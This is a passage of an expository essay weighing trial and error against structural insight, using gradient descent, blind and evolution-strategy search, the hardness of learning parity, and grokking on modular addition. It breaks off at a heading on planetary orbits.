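# Trial and error versus structural insight in solving hard problems

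## The claim in dispute and the terms it uses

Trial and error means making an attempt, measuring how well it does, and using the result to guide the next one. Structural insight means understanding why a solution works. Farmers used trial and error to breed better wheat for thousands of years without a theory of heredity. Einstein used structural insight when he developed his theory of gravity from the thought that a falling person feels no weight. The dispute is about which problems allow trial and error to replace structural insight.

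Neural networks have made the question sharper. These are computer systems whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than people reasoning them out. It repeatedly corrects the network using feedback, meaning any signal of how good an attempt is, from a pass or fail to a graded score. Such networks have overtaken many systems that experts built by hand, and in 2026 they helped to settle open conjectures in mathematics. Sutton (2019) had already concluded in *The Bitter Lesson* that methods that search and learn with more and more computation end up beating methods that rest on human understanding. Richard Ngo (2022), by contrast, holds in *Intuitions about solving hard problems* that hard scientific problems usually need a compelling insight. Much of the disagreement is about how slow trial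 and error is and what exactly it tries out.

### Gradient descent and blind tweaking

Gradient descent adjusts many numbers step by step in the direction that most reduces a measured error. Two numbers are enough to show how it works. Take the error

E(x, y) = (x − 3)² + 2(y + 1)².

The error is lowest, at 0, when x = 3 and y = −1. Suppose the search starts at (0, 0), where the error is 11. Calculus gives the slope of the error as 2(x − 3) for x and 4(y + 1) for y, so the slopes at the start are −6 and 4. These slopes form the gradient, which points in the direction where the error rises fastest. Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, changing each number by its slope times a small constant called the step size. With a step size of 0.1, x goes up by 0.6, y goes down by 0.4, and the error falls to 6.48. The slopes at the new point are −4.8 and 2.4, so the next step leads to (1.08,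 −0.64) and an error of 3.95. After ten steps the error is about 0.10.

Blind tweaking changes x and y at random, without using the slopes, then measures the error again and keeps the change if the error fell. A random move as long as the first step above might land near the same place. It could also go in the opposite direction, which raises the error to 16.88, or at a right angle to the gradient, which gives 11.88. This is tolerable with two numbers, because somewhat fewer than half of all directions lead downhill and a handful of tries will find a decent one.

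A random step makes little progress when there are many numbers to adjust. The cosine of the angle between a step and the best direction measures how much of the step goes in that direction, from all of it at 1 to none of it at 0. In n dimensions, the squares of the cosines between the best direction and n directions at right angles to each other add up to 1. A random direction therefore has an average squared cosine of 1/n and a typical cosine of about 1/√n, which is 0.01 for n = 10,000. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) proved a more precise result in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*. As n grows, the difference between a random angle and 90° approaches a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1/√n radians, or a little over half a degree at n = 10,000.

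Blind search takes more trials than one would expect from the cosine. Suppose the error is the squared distance from the bottom of a perfectly round bowl in 10,000 dimensions, and the search starts at distance 1. The gradient points straight away from the bottom, so one step of the right length in the opposite direction reaches it. On a random line with a cosine of 0.01, the best point has an error of 1 − 0.01², or 0.9999. A blind searcher who stops at the best point of every line needs about 10,000 lines to bring the error down to 0.37. The useful share of each step shrinks as 1/√n, and the gain per trial shrinks as the square of that share, 1/n. Real error surfaces are stretched rather than round, which slows gradient descent too, but by an amount that depends on the shape of the surface and not on the number of dimensions as such.

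Trying more directions before each move helps little. Among a million random directions in 10,000 dimensions, the best one typically has a cosine of only about 0.05. *Hyper-ES* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the best cosine in a batch goes to zero as the dimension grows, unless the batch size grows exponentially with the dimension.

Using the same measurements more cleverly does not avoid the need for extra trials. For bowl-shaped errors, *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) examines methods that see only pairs of error values and estimate the gradient from random perturbations. In n dimensions, these methods converge more slowly than methods given the gradient, by a factor of up to √n, and the paper proves that no method limited to the same information can do much better. Where the error falls with the square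 root of the number of trials, making up a factor of √n in accuracy takes n times as many trials. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, also reports that the number of trials needed in this setting grows at best in proportion to the dimension.

All this matters largely because the gradient can be computed without a separate measurement for each parameter. Backpropagation, the standard procedure in machine learning, works backwards through the steps of the calculation that produced the error and collects every slope in one pass. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that this takes less than six times as much computation as calculating the error once, and typically two to three times as much. The ratio does not depend on the number of parameters, which *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations*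 (2024) calls the cheap gradient principle. Backpropagation needs extra memory, because it must store or recompute the intermediate values.

Gradient descent also requires that somebody can write the error as a chain of steps that have slopes. A bare pass or fail has no slope, since a slightly altered wrong proof is usually still wrong. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page from the website of a book about the dangers of AI, describes the method as "a simple optimizer tweaking a hundred billion numbers by trial and error". That is fair insofar as nobody chooses any weight for a reason. But the optimizer derives the direction of each change from the known form of the calculation rather than guessing it, which is already a modest use of structure.

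A person who understands a system can use its structure to find a fault in far fewer tries than random search would take. Suppose one part has failed in a chain of 10,000 electronic components. Replacing parts at random would take about 5,000 tries on average. An engineer who knows that the signal runs along the chain can test it in the middle, rule out the working half and repeat, and will find the fault in about 14 tests.

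### Where blind trials work after all

Experiments since 2025 complicate the dispute. Evolution strategies are a blind method. They add random noise to all of a network's weights, score each noisy copy, and shift the original weights by an average of the noise, weighted by score. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) used them to fine-tune large language models, that is, to give networks that have already learned to predict text extra training on a particular task. The method worked directly on billions of parameters, which researchers had long assumed it could not do, and on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown it did significantly better than reinforcement learning, the usual way of training a model on rewards.

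Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, dropped even the sequence of steps. They made thousands of random changes to the weights of a pretrained model (one that has been through its long first phase of training), kept the 50 best versions and chose each answer by a vote among their outputs. On models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat standard methods that used the same amount of training compute. Gan and Isola note that part of the gain came from better formatting of answers. Running 50 models also takes 50 times as much compute as running one.

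Such guessing is hopeless from untrained weights, as the geometry predicts. Gan and Isola showed this with a small network that continues simple curves. Before any training, 1,000 random changes to its weights produced nothing useful. After training on a mixture of curve types, random changes produced many different plausible continuations, some of them good. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) offer a likely reason in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They found that adjusting a small number of combined parameters can fine-tune a pretrained model as effectively as adjusting all of them. If so, the n that determines how many blind trials are needed is the number of directions that matter to the task, which can be far smaller than the number of weights.

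Later work supports a cautious reading. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tried 300 random changes to each of 18 models and kept the 20 that scored best. On grade-school mathematics problems, some of these changes still helped on new questions in 12 of the models, but on average only a fifth of the selected changes held up. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that such methods need large populations of noisy copies when used for the pretraining itself. In the fine-tuning results, gradient descent had already done the pretraining, which takes more computation.

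In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) used blind trials to fine-tune a model of about 7 billion parameters on small Sudoku puzzles, with 30 noisy copies per step. Partway through training, all 30 copies began to score worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving. Noise of this size hurts every copy, but it hurts some less than others, and these differences still carry information about which directions are good. Averaging preserves the useful part of the step and partly cancels the rest. Using a simplified mathematical model, Dailey and colleagues calculate that the remaining sideways part is still √((n − 1)/N) times as long as the useful part, where n is the number of parameters and N the number of copies. With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, this factor is about 15,000, so the step can help only where sideways movement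 does little harm.

Gu and colleagues argue from the same geometry that the direct method is highly ineffective at this scale. They instead run a few gradient steps and then search blindly among combinations of the resulting directions, which reduces the search to 960 numbers for their smallest model. Their theorem about angles is sound, but it does not establish how much damage the sideways part does. The successful runs suggest that this damage is often small around a pretrained model.

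### Searching for a solution or for a solver

In the Sudoku experiment, as throughout the dispute, "trial and error" can refer either to solving a problem or to training a solver. Direct search means trying candidate solutions to the problem itself and keeping those that score better, as when someone fills in a Sudoku, checks for clashes and changes the digits that clash. The experiment used trial and error on 800 practice puzzles to adjust a model's weights. A trained solver is a model adjusted this way and then given a new puzzle, and it may write down the answer without trying any candidates. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes on AI and nanotechnology, wrote in a 2019 report that people typically apply learning algorithms "to train systems that do not themselves embody those algorithms". A reader quotes this line in the discussion under Ngo's post.

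Direct search needs a search space (the set of candidates it can produce) and feedback on each candidate. The best feedback comes from a verifier, a procedure that reliably decides whether a candidate is correct. For a construction (an explicit object with a required property, such as a counterexample or a faster algorithm), the verifier may be a short calculation. For a proof, it may be Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The two approaches can also be combined, as when a trained solver proposes candidates and a verifier scores them. People can then easily credit "trial and error" with a result that depended heavily on what the solver had learned beforehand, or on the person who chose the search space.

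The distinction also affects where to look for insight. It may lie in the process, if the solver finds the solution by understanding the problem. It may lie in the finished solution, which can exploit a regularity that played no part in the search. Or it may arise only in a person who studies the solution afterwards. For example, gradient descent has little insight into any particular task, but the network it produces may compute its answers by a compact and general rule. People may not be able to tell whether it does, because, as *Why does gradient descent matter?* stresses, engineers can read the training code but know very little about what the resulting numbers do.

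The term therefore needs a test, or each side will see insight wherever it suits the argument. From here on, structural insight means an observation that shortens the explanation, carries over to new cases and predicts where the method fails. In the two-number example, someone who runs the ten steps learns that the lowest error lies near (3, −1). Someone who studies the formula notices that each step multiplies the remaining distance in x by 1 − 2s and in y by 1 − 4s, where s is the step size. This observation replaces the list of steps and applies to any error that is a sum of such squares. It also predicts a failure that the ten steps did not reveal. When s is above 0.5, the multiplier for y is larger than 1 in size, so each step overshoots by more than the last and the error eventually grows without limit.

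A solver can pass each test for insight fully or only in part, and the tests can give conflicting results. A trained solver may do well on new cases even though nobody can briefly explain how. It then seems better to report which tests it passes than to argue over the word "insight".

### The general positions

Ngo's heuristic is that anyone who makes an important breakthrough on a hard scientific problem should be able to explain its key insight in an intuitively compelling way. Listeners should see that it is the kind of idea that would be a big insight if true, even if they don't believe it solves the problem. His best examples are Einstein's ideas that time is relative and that gravity is equivalent to acceleration. He also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's signs that a claimed proof of P ≠ NP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient computation, is wrong. One sign is that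 the author cannot immediately say why the argument fails for similar problems that are known to be easy, which is close to the test of predicting failure.

Ngo says his own best counterexample is the Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. Even after hearing the whole construction, a listener could reasonably have wondered whether it was important or just a complicated mess, especially before Turing had proved anything with it. Ngo also cites quantum mechanics, where physicists at first regarded quantization as a hack to make the equations work.

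The argument is weakened by its reliance on famous examples, because discoveries that explain well are more likely to become famous. The heuristic also describes a breakthrough only once somebody has made it, so it is compatible with a long stretch of blind trials beforehand, provided that someone can later say why the result works. Ngo was writing in a dispute over how to make AI systems safe, where the practical issue was which unfinished ideas deserve effort. A test of finished ideas is less helpful for deciding that.

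Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, disputed this point in the comments. He objected that Ngo judges Darwin and Einstein by their mature theories but Turing by his first sketch. He predicted that most great solutions will turn out to depend on some earlier step that did not look like an insight at all, and that a researcher who applied the heuristic from the start would have abandoned that step. Shimi had argued for the value of such steps two weeks before in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022), which notes that Copernicus's sun-centred system did not at first predict observations as well as the system it replaced, and that Einstein built on many unconvincing attempts to reconcile mechanics with electromagnetism. Ngo partly conceded. He wrote that he likes productive mistakes and mainly wants people to distinguish a claimed insight from the best lead they happen to have. But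 he denied applying a double standard, because Darwin's and Einstein's insights also took months or years of further work to become theories, and in Darwin's case decades.

Shimi's charge of hindsight also applies to his own examples, since nobody can call a mistake productive until it has produced something. His phrase comes from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who recalled that his friend Yutaka Taniyama made many mistakes, "mostly in the right direction". In a space with many dimensions, random mistakes almost never go in the right direction. Something must have guided Taniyama's mistakes, perhaps a partial grasp of structure that he could not yet put into words. If so, his case supports patience with unfinished ideas but gives little support to blind trial and error.

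Drexler objected on different grounds, arguing that making AI safe is an engineering task, an attempt to build something rather than to understand something that already exists. Spaceflight was a hard problem that engineers solved without a special compelling insight, and so was the long advance of computing from vacuum tubes to nanoscale electronics. Engineers improved many components and combined them, so it would be a mistake to ask which component solved the hard problem.

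This describes much engineering well, but both examples relied on existing theory. Rocket designers could calculate orbits from Newton's mechanics before anything flew, and transistor designers had the quantum theory of solids. Dividing a machine into components also uses structure. If 10,000 adjustable quantities fall into 100 components of 100 each, and engineers can test every component separately, then each search takes place in 100 dimensions. That only works if the components interact weakly or in known ways, and somebody has to find out whether they do. Drexler's cases do show that, once such knowledge exists, people can make enormous further progress by steady improvement.

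Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues from the history of AI research that methods built on researchers' knowledge of a subject are eventually overtaken by simpler methods that use far more computation. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan as though the amount available to them were fixed, so they build in what they know. This helps in the short term, but progress then plateaus. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Twenty years later, the same pattern appeared in Go, where programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, researchers abandoned hand-made definitions of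 edges and shapes.

The pattern is real and has mostly grown stronger since 2019. But Sutton grants that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances. Convolution applies one small filter at every position of an image. A filter of three by three pixels has nine weights, whereas a separate filter for each position of a 256 by 256 image would need about 590,000. This saving relies on the insight that an object remains the same when it moves across the image, which people built into the search space before training began. Sutton could fairly reply that this knowledge is very general, unlike a theory of how to recognise a cat.

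Sutton's cases also have plentiful feedback that is easy to get. A game has a winner, and a recording or a photograph can come with the correct label. The cases are weaker evidence about problems where feedback is rare or misleading. Cheaper computation also has limits. If every added element doubles the number of candidates, a thousandfold increase in computing power makes room for only about ten more elements. If search and learning solved a problem of that kind before anybody had found a way to narrow the search space, that would be strong evidence for Sutton's claim.

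## Parity and modular addition as tests of gradient descent

In Sutton's examples, a system can improve little by little because better attempts tend to score better. Parity is a small task where this fails. A computer draws strings of n bits, each 0 or 1, and labels every string by whether the number of 1s in k hidden positions is odd or even. The learner must use these examples to predict the labels of new strings. Gradient descent on ordinary networks fails at this once n and k are moderately large, though a method from school algebra solves it almost at once. Gradient descent does solve modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as a clock does with hours. People have been able to write down the rule contained in the resulting weights.

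### Why a partly right guess scores no better than chance

Suppose there are four bits and the hidden positions are 1, 2 and 3. A learner guesses 1, 2 and 4, so two of its three positions are right. The label is the parity of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and the guess gives the parity of x₁ + x₂ + x₄, so they agree exactly when x₃ = x₄. This holds for 8 of the 16 possible strings, so the guess does no better than a coin toss. The shorter guess "1 and 2" agrees with the label only when x₃ = 0, which is also true of 8 strings. Every other wrong guess does equally badly, because the positions in which it differs from the truth hold an odd number of 1s in exactly half of all strings. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) points out that such scores don't reveal which positions are correct until all of them are.

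Somebody who tries the sets one by one therefore learns from each failure only that this set was wrong. With n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 sets, and a computer that checks a million per second finishes in a fiftieth of a second. With k = 25 there are about 1.26 × 10¹⁴, and the same computer needs four years.

Gradient descent adjusts weights instead of guessing sets, but it gets no partial credit on parity either. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) compares the gradients that different parities would produce at the same setting of the weights. Averaged over all 2ⁿ parities, the squared distance between the gradient and its mean is at most G²/2ⁿ, where G² is a bound on the average squared slope of the network's output with respect to its weights. So for every network design, the gradient is almost the same whichever parity is the target.

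The proof uses the same geometry as the sum of squared cosines in blind search. For a squared error, the gradient depends on the target only through the target's correlation with the slope of the output. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so they behave like perpendicular directions. The slope's squared correlations with all the parities therefore add up to at most the slope's average square. Since there are 2ⁿ parities, the average squared correlation is tiny.

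The argument also works for smaller families. If the learner knows that k = 3 and n = 50, the typical difference between gradients can be as large as G divided by 140, the square root of 19,600. With k = 25, it is at most G divided by about 11 million. A gradient estimated from N random examples has a sampling error of roughly G/√N, so detecting the difference would take about 20,000 examples for k = 3 and about 10¹⁴ for k = 25.

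Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained a network on parities with a randomly chosen hidden set. The network was wide enough to represent every parity, but at around 30 bits it did no better than chance in a reasonable time. Their formal result assumes that gradients contain a small error, which can be far smaller than the rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic. An exact gradient could still reveal the target.

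These bounds concern an unknown parity, which leaves open whether a particular one might be easy to learn. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) closed much of this gap in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proving that networks with one hidden layer fail to learn any fixed parity above some minimal size when training uses slightly perturbed gradients. The starting weights can still matter. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) proves that when the hidden set contains all but a few positions, training can succeed from random weights of plus or minus 1 but fails, under certain conditions, from random weights drawn from a bell curve. For mid-sized sets, such as 25 of 50 positions, earlier work had already shown that training with large batches and limited precision fails from any starting weights.

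### Elimination and its weak point

The task becomes easy for anyone who notices that parity is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Let vᵢ be 1 if position i counts and 0 if it doesn't. For each labelled string, the vᵢ at the positions of its 1s add up to 0 if the label is even and 1 if it is odd. In the four-bit example, four strings are enough to find the hidden set without guessing. The string 1110 is odd and 1010 is even, so v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 1 and v₁ + v₃ = 0. Adding these equations gives v₂ = 1. The string 0110 is even, so v₃ = 1, and therefore v₁ = 1. Finally, 0011 is odd, so v₄ = 0.

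About n examples are enough for n bits. Sixty random strings of 50 bits determine the answer with less than a one in a thousand chance of failure. The elimination takes about 150,000 elementary operations whether k is 3 or 25, so one observation about structure makes the four-year search unnecessary.

The observation also predicts where the method breaks down. If some labels are wrong, adding equations compounds their errors. With 5 per cent of labels wrong, a sum of 20 equations is correct only about 56 per cent of the time. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) notes that the best known algorithm for noisy parities in n bits takes time that grows as 2 to the power of roughly n/log n, which is nearly exponential. Elimination therefore passes all three tests for structural insight, including the test of predicting where the method fails.

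### Hidden progress on small sets

Gradient descent does better when the hidden set is small. Barak and colleagues trained fifteen kinds of network on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits with two to four hidden positions. With at least one step size, each kind solved every problem size within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the random starts. The error typically stays near chance for a long time and then suddenly drops, as it would if the weights changed at random until they happened to reach the answer.

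The experiments contradict the idea that training works by random search. A random search is most likely to finish near the start, but none of a million runs did. Runs from the same starting weights took similar times even when they saw different examples. If training were random search, widening the network would amount to running more searches in parallel, but extra width soon stopped helping.

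In an example with five bits, the first step of gradient descent already separates the relevant positions from the rest. Suppose positions 1 and 2 determine the label, and write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the label is the product x₁x₂. A single neuron adds up all five bits with equal weights and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The gradient for weight i depends on how well the majority sign of the five bits correlates with x₁x₂xᵢ. For i = 1 this product is x₂, because x₁ times itself is 1, and the correlation is 3/8. For i = 3 the product has three factors, and the correlation is only −1/8. With a step size of 1 and the error that Barak and colleagues use for this example, gradient descent raises weights 1 and 2 by 3/16 and lowers the other three by 1/16.

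This is compatible with partly right guesses being worthless. Different parities have no overlap with each other, but a majority vote overlaps slightly with many small parities, and gradient descent can amplify that overlap long before the error changes. The overlap shrinks roughly as n to the power −(k − 1)/2, so the number of examples needed to detect it quickly becomes very large as k grows. The proof by Barak and colleagues for standard networks also needs specially chosen starting weights and batches of about nᵏ examples, and in their experiments the training time grew more steeply at larger n.

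Hidden progress therefore shows that gradient descent isn't searching blindly on such tasks, but k = 25 remains out of reach. In 2025, *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* still tested a faster training method on only 400 bits with k = 2, 100 bits with k = 3 and 50 bits with k = 4. The 50-bit task has the most candidate sets, 230,300, which can be checked one by one in a quarter of a second. Gradient descent does have one advantage over elimination here, because Barak and colleagues showed in both analysis and experiments that it can tolerate some wrong labels.

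### Targets that networks can learn in stages

A large parity becomes learnable when the target also rewards smaller ones. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, trained one network design on two targets over 30 bits. One target was the parity of ten positions, and the network never got beyond a trivial error. The other was a sum of ten parities:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀.

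It contains the same hard parity as its last term, and the network learned it almost perfectly. Measurements during training showed that the network learned the terms in order of size.

The difference comes from the number of candidates in each search. There are about 30 million ways to choose 10 positions out of 30. In the staircase, the single bit x₁ is one of 30 candidates, and fitting it removes a tenth of the initial squared error. After that, 29 positions could extend it to the next term, then 28, and so on down to 21, for a total of 255 candidates.

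Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turned this into a general measure called the leap. The leap is the largest number of new positions that any one term adds when the target's terms are arranged to keep that number as small as possible. A staircase of four terms has leap 1, while the parity x₁x₂x₃x₄ alone has leap 4. They conjecture that the number of training steps grows as n for leap 1 and as n to the power of the leap minus one for larger leaps. With 100 bits, that is about a hundred steps for the staircase and a million for the lone parity, up to constants and logarithmic factors. They proved a version of this for two-layer networks trained by a modified procedure on bell-curve inputs instead of bits, so the general rule remains a conjecture.

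People can also supply the missing steps through the feedback. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks to find the parity of the number of upward slopes in sets of k small images, each containing a sloping line. When they scored only the final answer, training slowed sharply as k grew and, for large enough k, made no visible progress in 20,000 steps. When they also scored the network's output for each line, the network did far better in 2,500 steps. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that a simple network can even learn parity in a single update if training provides the correct parity at every intermediate stage.

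These results explain much of why gradient descent succeeds in practice, provided that practical problems contain such stages. They also show that insight may enter unnoticed through the labels, because anyone who labels the intermediate parities of a hidden set must already know the set. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) reduces this dependence by letting the network develop its own intermediate signals, but a person who knew how parities build on each other still chose its training schedule, which moves from the parity of the first k bits to that of the first k + 1.

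### Networks that imitate other algorithms

Despite the lower bounds, gradient descent can learn large parities with a specially built network. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that, for any learning task that some algorithm can solve efficiently, there is a network of reasonable size that does equally well when trained by gradient descent. Training starts from carefully chosen weights and processes one example at a time. The updates carry out the steps of the other algorithm, using the weights as its memory. Such a network could run elimination and find a parity of 25 positions.

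Processing examples one at a time is essential. An update from one example can record that example, but an average over a very large batch preserves little except correlations, which are nearly zero for parities. Abbe and Sandon proved that noisy gradient descent on large batches can't learn large parities from any starting point, so the bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues still applies to that method.

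The universality theorem shows that a claim about what gradient descent "cannot" do is incomplete unless it specifies the network and the kind of training. But the theorem is poor evidence that trial and error can replace insight, because the designer builds the successful algorithm into the starting weights. The designer can choose these weights without knowing which parity is the target, but must already know how to learn parities. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to use gradient descent in place of the algorithm it imitates.

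### The 2021 theorem on gradient descent

*The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) examines how hard it is to find a point where gradient descent would stop. People sometimes cite its main theorem as a further limit on what gradient descent can learn, but that is a different question. Given formulas for a smooth function on a bounded region and for its gradient, the task is to find any point where the next step would lower the function by less than some tolerance ε. Such a point always exists and is easy to check. The paper proves that finding one is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD ∩ PLS, even when the region is a two-dimensional square. Researchers believe that this class contains problems with no efficient algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

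The difficulty arises only at extreme precision. If the function lies between 0 and 1, each step before gradient descent stops lowers it by at least ε, so the method takes at most 1/ε steps. A tolerance of one millionth allows at most a million steps. A tolerance of 10⁻³⁰ is barely longer to write down, but it raises the limit to 10³⁰ steps. At moderate precision gradient descent is efficient even in many dimensions, and for bowl-shaped (convex) functions the problem is easy at any precision. Paul Goldberg, who helped prove the theorem, described the result as "a kind of worst-case hardness" in Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Discover Limits of Major Research Algorithm*. The same article reports that the method remains fast and effective for most uses.

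The theorem also doesn't establish whether the network predicts well at the point where training stops. On a large parity, training can reach a nearly flat region where the network still predicts at chance. Reaching that region quickly doesn't help, because the gradient barely depends on which parity is the target. A parity bound is therefore better evidence about learning, though it too is partly a worst-case result. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) uses parities to prove that full-batch gradient descent can't efficiently learn every function that modest networks can represent, and adds that gradient descent may still learn most of them.

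### Grokking

Modular addition is related to parity, which is addition modulo 2 of k hidden bits, but it involves only two numbers, and the network sees both. It is difficult because the network receives the numbers as unrelated symbols. Nothing in the input indicates that 8 comes after 7, so at first the network can answer only by memorising the addition table.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers (the network design behind modern language models) on part of such tables and tested them on the rest. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Its accuracy on that half was almost perfect in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half stayed close to chance until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. They called this late jump from memorising to generalising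 "grokking".

For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalised within the available training, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table. On a table of permutations, weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero at every step, more than halved the number of examples needed to generalise compared with most other changes to training.

### Addition by waves

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out what it had learned. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs of numbers, or about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The network soon memorised the training pairs, and after around 10,000 passes through the data it reached almost perfect accuracy on the others.

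The network turned out to add numbers by rotating around a circle, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B,
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.

For example, on a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 8 + 7 becomes A = 240° and B = 210°. Their cosines are −0.5 and −0.866, and their sines are −0.866 and −0.5. The first identity gives cos(A + B) = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0, and the second gives sin(A + B) = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. This is the position of 90°, or 3 o'clock, because A + B = 450° is one full turn plus 90°. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate c as cos(A + B − 30°c), computed from the same numbers. The score is highest, at 1, for c = 3 and lowest, at −1, for c = 9.

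The scores for 2 and 4 are 0.866, however, only slightly below the right answer's 1. A second wave that turns five times as fast widens the margin. It adds another 1 for c = 3 but −0.866 for 2 and 4, so the right answer totals 2 while 2 and 4 total 0. The highest-scoring wrong candidates are now 1 and 5, which total 1. The trained network used five such waves, which turn 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as fast as the slowest possible wave.

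This also shows why gradient descent can make gradual progress on modular addition. A partly built mechanism helps, whereas a partly correct set of bits does not help with parity. A single wave gives the right answer the top score and rules out the opposite side of the circle, and each further wave improves the margin.

Nanda and colleagues had several independent reasons to believe that the network works this way. The weights that encode the input numbers had significant components at only six of 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of these. A sum of five waves in a + b − c accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in one frequency explained over 85 per cent of the neuron's variation.

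The strongest evidence that the pattern in the weights was not a coincidence came from removing parts of the computation. Taking out any one of the five frequencies made the error clearly worse. Removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70 per cent, so the rest was mostly noise. Removing the ten directions in the network that carry the sines and cosines of those frequencies raised the error to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 for guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

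The mechanism also explains the sudden jump. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at each stage of training using only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. From then until about pass 9,400, the wave mechanism grew steadily while accuracy on new pairs hardly changed, much as progress on sparse parities was hidden at first. Over the next 4,600 passes or so, weight decay removed the memorised answers, which need larger weights than the waves, and the test error didn't fall sharply until then. But these measures depend on knowing the final mechanism, and they couldn't predict when the jump would come.

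*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, says that researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely in grokking. If memorising and generalising compete under weight decay, a network that has generalised should go back to memorising when it is trained further on too few examples. The review reports that experiments confirmed this prediction.

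The trained network does well on the tests for structural insight, but not as well as the identity that people extracted from it. This wave rule is short and covers thousands of pairs left out of the network's training. As a written formula, it also works for any modulus, but the network has symbols only for 0 to 112, so it can't add modulo 127 without new training. Although gradient descent produced the mechanism, people needed a knowledge of trigonometry and much manual work to recognise it.

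### How general and how clean the mechanism is

Later researchers asked whether other networks add in the same way. Earlier work had distinguished two mechanisms. The "clock" mechanism multiplies waves, as in the identities above, while the "pizza" mechanism roughly averages the two numbers' positions on the circle. Averaging works badly for numbers on opposite sides, because their midpoint is the centre, which gives no direction. One measure used to distinguish the mechanisms is close to 1 if the network's score for the correct answer doesn't depend on how far apart the two numbers are. The earlier work reported 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network.

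McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that such differences are superficial and that transformers and simpler networks all use an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under the exact theorem, for example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 identify a number from 0 to 11. Similarly, each wave in a network narrows the answer down to a rough group of candidates, and several waves together identify it. The theory predicts that for many networks the required number of waves grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their experiments confirmed this. The theory is a stronger form of insight than a description of one network because testing it on other networks could have shown it to be false. It applies to different networks partly because it describes the algorithm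 at a level where clock and pizza count as the same.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) instead varied the learning rule while training networks to add modulo 31. The clock measure was between 0.976 and 0.990 for every run of every rule the paper checked, so these networks were, if anything, closer to the clock than the original example. The wave mechanism is therefore not specific to one training procedure, at least for this task.

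The mechanism is cleanest in networks simple enough to solve by hand. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) describes a two-layer network whose exact trained solution is known. Its neurons produce many combinations of waves besides the useful one. The peaks of these extra waves fall at random places and cancel on average, while the useful waves line up at the right answer. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, by contrast, 79 neurons didn't fit the simple formula well.

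Researchers have also begun to explain how training arrives at the waves. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete within each neuron, and which one prevails depends on how strong each wave is at the start and how well its peaks line up. The frequencies a network ends up with therefore depend on chance, although the overall method stays the same.

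*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that such explanations assume waves, because they describe the weights as sums of waves before asking how the waves develop. Waves can represent modular addition, but this doesn't prove that training had to find them. The paper instead tries to derive the preference for waves from the training examples and the first gradients they produce. If that succeeds, people could predict the mechanism from the task before training a network, which nobody did when grokking was first observed.

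## Planetary orbits, from Kepler's fits to Newton's law

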